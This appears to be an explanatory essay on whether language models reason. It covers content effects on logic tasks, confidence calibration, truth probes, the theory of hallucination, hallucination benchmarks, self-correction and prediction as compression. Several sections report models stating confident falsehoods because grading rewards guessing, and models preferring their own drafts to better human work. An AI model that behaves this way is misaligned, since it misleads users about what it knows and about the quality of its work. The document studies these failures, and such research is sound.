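The comparison with language models largely began with *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, a 2022 preprint by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, published in 2024 as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. The researchers wrote new problems, so that the models couldn't have read the answers, and gave them to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5.

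Content affected people and models in the same direction. Both tended to accept syllogisms with believable conclusions, whether or not the syllogisms were valid. In the selection task, both generally did better with realistic rules, such as one requiring passengers leaving the US to show a passport, than with arbitrary ones, such as one linking plural words to positive emotions. Content hardly affected accuracy on very easy inferences. The models were also less confident about the syllogisms and easy inferences that people took longer to answer.

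The large models generally did better than people and made different mistakes. They were less prone to matching, and more likely to pick a card like the K, to which the rule doesn't apply. Everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a guess had a one in six chance of being right, and people as a group did not do significantly better than that. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only with realistic rules.

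Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have acquired these effects by copying human mistakes from their training text, or by developing the same habit independently. The second could happen because most of what people write is believable, so relying on content helps to predict it, just as it helps people in familiar situations. If the models copied the mistakes, their similarity to people is a weaker reply to sceptics, because it reveals more about the text than about how the models solve problems.

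Belief bias has nearly disappeared in some newer models. Poddar and colleagues compared syllogisms in which logic and belief agree with ones in which they conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on the first kind and 98.6% on the second, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.3% and 53.6%. But Llama's gap probably overstates its bias, because the researchers counted syllogisms with nonsense words as unbelievable. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore score 78% and 26%, even without any beliefs about the subject. Llama did tend to call arguments invalid, and it recognised only 47% of the valid ones.

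Content effects persist in the selection task. Abe and colleagues tested rules about what people must do, such as that a nurse must wear gloves if there is a blood spill, and arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved every problem about what people must do and 70% of the arbitrary ones, whereas fewer than 10% of people solve the standard abstract version. When the reasoning models chose unnecessary cards on arbitrary rules, those cards more often did not match the rule's wording, unlike in typical matching errors.

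Telling a model to write out its steps doesn't always remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often wrote logical-looking steps that led to the plausible answer instead of the valid one.

### Soup on the table

Because few people check syllogisms in daily life, Studdiford and Lupyan tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday causes and effects in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026). Each of the 433 problems was a very short story with a blank and two options for filling it.

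In one story, the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove. People and models correctly answered that the soup gets warmer. In another, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, since nothing is heating it, but both people and models often failed to choose "colder". Yet when told that the soup got colder, people did well at working out that it must have been on the table.

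People's accuracy varied a great deal between kinds of story:

| Example | Right answer | People's accuracy on this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is the cup wet or dry? | Wet | 0.92 |
| An empty glass is on the table. Ali fills the sink. Is the glass wet or dry? | Dry | 0.79 |
| Ali tilts the right side of a seesaw down. Does the left side go up or down? | Up | 0.88 |
| Ali is behind a statue and turns around. Is Ali behind it or in front of it? | Behind | 0.70 |
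| Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. Is Chicago north or south of Ali? | North | 0.64 |
| A painting is north of Ali, who turns around. Is it north or south of Ali? | North | 0.58 |

People averaged 0.71 overall, where guessing would give 0.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87, but their errors were less like people's. The much smaller gemma-4-12b averaged only 0.61, but its answers matched people's best, and its scores across the different kinds of story had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs. DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people in one respect, since it tended to write longer chains of thought for the problems that people found harder.

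Changing an incidental word could greatly change people's answers. 79% said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so when the coffee was replaced with stew. Inattention doesn't explain such errors well, because a second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again, and wrote justifications for them.

But some of these answers may not be mistakes. People usually mention a stove in a story for a reason, so participants may have assumed that the stew ended up on it. Guessing would give a score of 50%, so a score below 1% suggests that nearly everyone understood the story in the same unintended way. Even so, their knowledge of stew influenced the answer, whereas an abstract rule about heat would treat stew and coffee alike.

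### Switching off attention heads

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models that produced the human-like answers. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the right answer, such as putting the painting south of Ali, and three that changed only an incidental detail, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. They patched the activations of one attention head at a time from a variant into the original problem. If the incidental changes affected the answer more, they classed the head as content-sensitive. If changes to the relation did, they classed it as structure-sensitive. (The paper sometimes calls these heads "neurons".)

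The models had both content-sensitive and structure-sensitive attention heads. When the researchers switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the models' answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models generalise in human-like ways because they match patterns.

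This is good evidence that the content-sensitive heads matter, but the comparison with randomly chosen control heads is slightly uneven. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off disturbs more of the later computation. A follow-up used stories that differed only in words like "coffee" and "stew". Its outcome was partly guaranteed, since only something sensitive to content could respond to that difference. The more informative result is that activity in these heads predicted which words would mislead people.

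The conclusion about people rests on the similarity between their answers and the models', because nobody switched off parts of a human brain to test it. Two systems can give the same answers by different procedures, as neural networks that do modular (clock) addition can. The researchers also couldn't look inside the most accurate models. Those models may represent the situation more abstractly, or they may have learned to choose abstractions that better suit the task, which Studdiford and Lupyan think is more likely.

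### Two ways to read the shared failures

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if sensitivity to content disqualified a system from reasoning, people wouldn't reason either, an implication they find dubious. They conclude that pattern matching is a way of reasoning, and often a sensible one. Everyday events depend on many particular details, so ignoring those details in favour of an abstract rule rarely helps. Their conclusion fits a definition like Buckner's, on which recognising the right kind of similarity can be an inference.

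Someone with a stricter definition can accept the same results and conclude that people often don't reason. A student who chooses the 4 because the rule mentions even numbers isn't applying a rule of logic, though she may at other times. The experiments can't settle this disagreement because it is about what to call reasoning.

Content effects also don't show that people lack general rules. Millière and Buckner suggest that these effects can arise when associations help or interfere with steps that don't depend on content.

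Irrelevant content affects people's answers too, which refutes the common inference that a system doesn't reason if its answers depend on such content. But this shared failing doesn't show that language models reason. A faulty calculator and a tired accountant can get the same sum wrong, and the accountant's mistake isn't evidence of how the calculator works.

### Learning a rule and keeping to it

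A sceptic can answer that people can go beyond their first reactions by learning a rule, stating it, and using it to correct themselves. In *Logic and Reasoning*, the logician Johan van Benthem (2007) recalls a psychologist who had never met a participant who failed to understand the solution to Wason's task once someone explained it. Studdiford and Lupyan also grant that people can step back and notice their errors.

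But people who know a rule don't always follow it. Wason explained to participants that the rule in his selection task didn't work in reverse, but very few then solved the task completely. Mathematicians and mathematics students still get the abstract version right less than half the time, as Lampinen and colleagues report. In an earlier study by Lupyan, people who could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still said 798 was "less even" than 400.

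Current models can state such rules too, but they have probably read textbook explanations of Wason's task. Applying a rule to unfamiliar content is a better test. The four best models in Poddar and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on a syllogism and its nonsense-word version at least 96% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also learned and applied the rules of the ARC games. So the ability to learn a rule and use it on new material no longer distinguishes people from the best models.

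Like people, models can also state a rule without following it. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added in a different way, and gpt-oss-120b did much worse on problems with arbitrary cards than on problems with rules about gloves, although the logic was the same.

Self-correction is harder to compare between people and models. Van Benthem's anecdote is about people who accepted a solution after someone else explained it, which is easier than noticing the mistake alone. Studdiford and Lupyan gave participants a second chance and asked them to justify their answers, but many defended the error. None of these studies ran a fair test. That would require explaining the same mistake to people and models, then checking whether they avoid it in a problem with different content and whether they catch it themselves if they repeat it.

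## Whether models can tell their correct answers from their wrong ones

To correct a mistake without help, a person or a model must be able to recognize it. This involves four abilities that are easy to confuse. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It *discriminates* if it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. The other two abilities are declining to answer when the answer would probably be wrong, and finding and repairing errors.

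### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. They differ only in the confidence they state:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | Perfect | 0.5 |
| 90% for 60 answers, of which 54 are right; 15% for the other 40, of which 6 are right | Perfect | 0.875 |
| 99% for every right answer, 95% for every wrong one | Poor | 1 |

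The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence scores 0.5, no better than chance, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A model that reports 99% confidence in its correct answers and 95% in its wrong ones is badly overconfident, but its users could correct for this by treating 95% as 0% once they noticed that those answers were always wrong. If a model reports the same confidence for every answer, users can't use that number to tell which answers are wrong.

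Discrimination lets a model decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong. If the model in the middle row declined the 40 questions on which its confidence was 15%, it would be right on 54 of the remaining 60, but it would lose six right answers. Repairing an answer is harder still, because the model has to come up with a better one.

### Four ways to measure confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. But the reply is also generated text, and may reflect how people usually express confidence rather than anything about this particular answer.

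Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Each reply looked confident, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing. The method misses errors that a model repeats every time.

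Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence in the answer. They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Researchers can also train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right.

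In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), the philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that models may well have *credences*, or degrees of belief, although the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual experimental methods may not track them, so the confidence levels that researchers report could be generally false.

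Repeated sampling shows why this is a reasonable worry. Its result depends on the *temperature*, a setting in the program that picks the tokens. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it answers "Canberra" 80% of the time. At 0.5, the figure is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94$$

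although nothing inside the model has changed. Token probabilities have a different problem. "Canberra" might get only 0.5 because the model might begin with "The capital is" instead, which is uncertainty about wording and not about geography.

This objection matters most for definitions of reasoning that require beliefs. Someone who only wants to know which answers to trust can use any number that is reliably higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, whether or not it is a credence.

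Training can also change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning.

### Signals that the answer does not reflect

Several studies have found that a model's activations contain more information about whether an answer is right than its behaviour shows. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) found this information concentrated in the tokens that state the answer. In some cases a model usually gave a wrong answer even though a probe could pick out the right one from its occasional alternatives. But probes trained on one kind of question often worked poorly on another, so the study found no single signal of correctness that works for every kind of question.

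A probe might succeed just by recognising hard questions. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The researchers counted how often the right answer scored higher, using either the model's own output probabilities or a probe. Across three models, the probe's results were 40% better on average. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

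People also recognise names that they can't recall, so this gap isn't unique to machines. The model may not be able to easily use the information that the probe detects, because the probe may combine clues that the model never combines. Researchers trained the probe on answers they had labelled right or wrong.

Reasoning models have a similar gap. They often reach an answer partway through a chain of thought and then keep checking it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang and colleagues trained probes to judge whether these intermediate answers were correct. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by 24% without lowering accuracy. The activations therefore carried a good signal that the work was finished, which the models did not fully use.

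### Probes and the word "not"

These results depend on the probes detecting correctness rather than something that usually accompanies it. The earlier example of probes that often did worse than chance once "not" was added to the statements comes from Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023).

Levinstein and Herrmann also examined a method that needs no labels. It searches for a direction in the activations along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Other properties besides truth also meet this condition. If most people believe a statement, for example, most people don't believe its negation, so the method could find a direction that tracks popular opinion instead.

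Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for the failure on negations in *Truth is Universal*. They found two relevant directions in the activations. Along one, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, the sides swap when the statement is negated. In a simplified version with the two directions at right angles, write *t* = 1 for a true statement and -1 for a false one, and *s* = 1 for a plain statement and -1 for a negated one. The statement's position is then

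$$(t \cdot a,\; t \cdot s \cdot b)$$

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two signals. A probe trained only on plain statements has no reason to separate the signals, and learns to use both. Its score for a new statement is

$$t(a^2 + s\,b^2)$$

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, true plain statements score 5 and false ones score -5, so the probe classifies all of them correctly. But true negated statements score -3 and false ones score 3, so it misclassifies all of those. Training on both kinds of statement lets the probe use the stable direction. With this change, the researchers distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy.

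So a probe can pass an easy test while measuring the wrong thing, even if the model does carry information about truth. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), also shifted models' activations along a truth direction and made the models treat false statements as true, which is evidence that the models use this information. All of this work concerns simple factual statements, though, and a step in a long argument is much harder to classify.

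### Why fitting text produces errors

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations in base models to a failure to distinguish true statements from false ones.

Imagine a judge who has to sort texts into valid ones and errors. Half of the texts are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can act as the judge if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

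$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of texts the judge misclassifies. $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid texts, usually much smaller than the number of errors. $\delta$ compares how often the model's output and the training text are above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues call it a measure of miscalibration, but it concerns the probabilities of whole texts, and a small $\delta$ is a much weaker requirement than the calibration discussed above. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small.

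The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can fail. If it accepts 6% of all errors, each of those errors has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up more than 6% of what the model generates. If it also rejects 14% of valid text, the model has given that text too little probability, and apart from the two small correction terms, the missing 14% goes to errors. The model therefore errs at least about 20% of the time, which is twice the judge's misclassification rate of 10%, the average of 6% and 14%.

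Some facts follow no pattern that a judge could learn. A stranger's name doesn't reveal their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

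The theorem doesn't depend on next-token prediction or transformers, so it doesn't support the idea that language models hallucinate because they produce one word at a time. It also doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable. A program that used a fixed database and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be a bad model of how people write.

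The bound is weaker where answers follow from a rule, because a good enough model can learn the rule. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the one D. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, would have counted a correct proof of a new theorem as an error. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier version's only standard of truth was whether a statement belonged to the distribution of documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version allows any division into valid texts and errors.

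### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

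Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, an answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

so it is better to decline, which scores 0. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.2 and is worth giving. In general, if a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the right penalty is

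$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, which is a slip.)

Stating the threshold also allows a better test. Researchers can raise it from 50% to 75% to 90% and check whether the model declines more questions each time and gets a larger share of the rest right. The model doesn't need to state its confidence as a percentage to pass.

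This account of the incentives is convincing, but it doesn't measure how much of any particular model's guessing comes from them. The tests have begun to change a little. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, now bases 5% of its overall index on not giving wrong answers to factual questions and 10% on accuracy on the same questions.

### From 4% to 59%

Those factual questions belong to a test called AA-Omniscience, which covers subjects such as law, health and software. Models can't look anything up, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

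$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

The rate is therefore a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. In November 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

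The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the rates, the net scores make it possible to work out roughly what each model did with every 100 questions:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
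| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

Argon has a very low rate but also gave fewer right answers, and it finishes slightly behind Opus. Opus gave about seven more right answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. If the two models had the same knowledge and Opus just declined fewer questions, then only about a third of its extra answers were right, and with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining those questions.

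One likely reason for the spread is that the instructions don't define "confident". Two models that are equally good at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones could get very different rates if one answered at 30% confidence and the other waited for 90%. This is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold. Companies don't explain how they train models to decline, so we can't tell from the rates alone whether a model has a low threshold or is bad at recognizing its wrong answers.

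*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, found that overall capability did not reliably predict a model's hallucination rate. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

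The choice of questions also affects the rate. Artificial Analysis revised the set in October, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the old set, compared with 4% on the revised one, whereas GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed. Companies' own figures can differ even more. OpenAI's launch announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% about three hours later, according to Fortune (2026). Artificial Analysis put it at about 50%, which is too far from OpenAI's figures for them to be measuring the same thing.

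The circuits that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest how a model declines to answer a question. Features for "can't answer" were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. When asked about a made-up person, the model declined to answer, but when the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, it invented facts about the person. The model also made an error without this intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model couldn't supply the fact. Such a mechanism distinguishes familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, which is only a rough guide to whether an answer is right.

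More thinking doesn't always help. One test uses questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 challenged the question about 45% of the time, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more computing per answer, did so only about 35% of the time. The test's creator, Peter Gostev, observed that reasoning models often use the extra effort to rationalise the nonsense.

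### Learning to repair an answer

A model that reviews its own answers can make them worse overall if it can't reliably tell the wrong ones from the right ones. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 answers right, then reviews them all. If it fixes five of its ten mistakes but changes nine of its right answers to wrong ones, its score falls from 90 to 86.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues at Google asked models to review their own solutions to school maths problems without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two, and GPT-3.5's fell slightly, from 75.9% to 74.7%. Some of the earlier studies that reported improvements had used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did this too, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%. So the model could often produce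 a better answer when told that its first was wrong, but it was much worse at detecting the error on its own.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make models better at correcting their own mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded Gemini 1.5 Flash for getting a problem right on its second attempt, with an extra reward for improving on the first. Before the training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on competition maths from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterwards, it raised accuracy modestly, from 60% to 64.4%.

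R1-Zero began rechecking its work without being specifically rewarded for it. If checking a result sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, rewarding right answers will strengthen the checking. But a model that writes a phrase like "wait" is not always checking its work. Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that base models already wrote such phrases, and that responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

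Some of the earlier failure seems to have been habit. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui put the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. On average, 14 models without reasoning training failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in the user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise the mistakes but didn't normally check for them. Tsui argues that the examples used in ordinary fine-tuning rarely show someone making an error and correcting it, whereas in reinforcement learning a model can learn that correcting errors is rewarded.

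The usual reward still has a gap, because it is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-supported answer. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence with each answer, and subtracted the squared difference between that confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For a model that is right 60% of the time and always claims certainty, the average reward is

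$$0.6 - 0.4 \times 1^2 = 0.2$$

If it states 60% instead, the average reward is

$$0.6 - (0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2) = 0.36$$

The model from the earlier table that gave some answers 90% confidence and others 15% would earn an average reward of 0.495, so this reward favours discrimination as well as calibration. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it without reducing accuracy.

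All of these methods need checkable answers, which much professional work lacks. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues more broadly that language models have no ground truth to learn from. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

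That preference is a failure to tell better work from worse, and a model that ranks its own draft above a better one has no reason to revise it. The preference may depend more on style than on content. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. The ability to check a sum or a proof hasn't yet carried over to judging a research report.

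### Whether reasoning requires it

Someone who thinks reasoning requires the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones can point to the difference between drawing a conclusion and merely arriving at one. Under the taking condition, a reasoner must regard her premises as supporting her conclusion. It is hard to see in what sense a system does this if it is just as confident when its steps are bad as when they are good. Boghossian also ties reasoning to responsibility, and we expect a responsible thinker to withdraw a conclusion when she sees that it doesn't follow. On this view, a model that guesses whenever it lacks an answer is missing something essential to reasoning.

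The opposite answer is that judging one's reasoning is a separate skill from reasoning. Boghossian himself accepts that bad reasoning is still reasoning, and Studdiford and Lupyan found that people who make a mistake in reasoning often can't tell at the time. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's bare inferential transitions need no self-assessment, since a rule can link premises to a conclusion without anything monitoring the result. Young children draw inferences long before they can say how reliable those inferences are.

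The second answer is more plausible for a single step. If every inference had to come with a correct assessment of itself, much human thought would not count as reasoning. The assessment would presumably need assessing too, which leads back to the tortoise's regress.

Constructing a long argument differs from recalling a fact. Someone searching for a proof has to abandon most of the paths she tries, and she can do that only if she can tell, better than chance, which ones are going wrong. A proof checker doesn't show which path to take, so the models that produced the proofs of autumn 2026 must have had some of this ability, unless their human partners or the surrounding software supplied all of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't count against this, because recalling an obscure fact gives a model nothing to work through and check.

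## Whether intelligence is prediction

Reasoning means drawing a conclusion from premises, while most people use "intelligence" to mean a broader ability to handle many kinds of problems. So a system could reason without being intelligent. For example, a program that can only apply modus ponens meets the computational definitions of reasoning, but few people would call it intelligent.

It is harder to say whether a system could be intelligent without reasoning, because definitions of intelligence differ. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote a statement by 52 experts that lists reasoning alongside planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. They regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and allow that very different abilities could have the same effect. On their view, a machine that coped with every problem without drawing any inferences would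 still be intelligent. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rules this out by defining intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

Some researchers think that intelligence is fundamentally the ability to predict. If they are right, saying that a language model "only predicts the next token" doesn't show that it lacks intelligence, because its training task exercises that ability.

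### Predicting and compressing

The case for prediction starts with data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a predictor, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits (binary digits) as possible. A token that the predictor gave a probability of $p$ costs

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. If $p$ is 0.5, the cost is 1 bit. If $p$ is 0.01, the cost is 6.64 bits. Good predictions therefore make short files.

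Arithmetic coding achieves this. The predictor divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible next tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. The sender keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the next token, and so on. After a token with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, the remaining part has a width of 0.005. The sender then transmits a binary number that lies inside it. Each bit halves the range of numbers the sender could mean, so picking out a width of 0.005 takes about 7.64 bits, 1 for the first token and 6.64 for the second. The receiver runs the same predictor and repeats the divisions to recover the tokens. Rounding adds a bit or two to the total, however long the text is.

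Pretraining reduces this same quantity, except that the usual loss uses natural logarithms. In the earlier example of a model reading "The cat is walking in", the three predicted tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.25, so they would take 1, 3 and 2 bits to encode. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that anyone who trains a language model is also training a compressor.

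Conversely, any compression program can serve as a predictor if you try each possible continuation and see how much longer the compressed file gets. Each extra bit halves the continuation's probability. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a common file compression program, in this way to fill in the missing halves of pictures. The results were much noisier than a language model's, though neither produced coherent pictures.

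### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Data can be compressed only if they contain some regularity. A file of a trillion zeros, for example, can be replaced by a very short program that prints them. A string's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A long random string has high Kolmogorov complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

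In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff used this idea to define a predictor that exploits every regularity a computer could express. It runs all possible prediction programs at once and mixes their predictions. The probability it gives to a sequence $x$ is

$$S(x) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, q(x)$$

where $q$ stands for each program in turn, $q(x)$ is the probability that this program gives to the sequence, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weighting, so short programs count for far more than long ones. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

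Legg and Hutter illustrate the principle with a question from intelligence tests, which asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10, because the *k*th number is 2*k*. But the formula

$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$$

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58. The four numbers can't decide between the two rules. If the first rule takes 20 bits to write as a program and the second takes 60, Solomonoff's predictor favours 10 over 58 by a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

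Over a whole sequence, the total prediction loss of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, measured in bits, is guaranteed to be at most the best program's loss plus the length of that program. If some 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, the ideal predictor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, even if the sequence is a billion symbols long.

Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. It is still useful as a standard that makes the claim that intelligence is prediction precise. Under this standard, a more intelligent system would come closer to Solomonoff's predictor on more kinds of data.

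### A text model that compressed pictures

Delétang and colleagues tested how general a language model's predictions are. They used Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion weights, which had trained on text. They cut photographs into small grey patches, turned each pixel into one byte, and gave the model the bytes as if they were writing. They did the same with recordings of speech. The compressed sizes, as percentages of the original, were:

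| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (designed for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (designed for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech. On either set of figures, a model trained on text beat programs designed for pictures and sound. It did so by adapting to each sample, and its predictions improved as more of the sample entered the context. The small transformer was also trained to predict text but more than doubled the size of the photographs, so this training doesn't automatically produce the same flexibility.

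However, the receiver also needs a copy of the predictor. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and each set of test data was one gigabyte. With the model included, the "compressed" files are about 140 times the size of the originals, far larger than gzip's. Solomonoff's guarantee also includes the length of the program. A large model reduces the total size only when it is used to compress an enormous amount of data.

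Compressing the pictures also requires less understanding than it may seem to. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and PNG uses this similarity to compress a photograph without recognising anything in it. Chinchilla may have found subtler regularities of the same kind.

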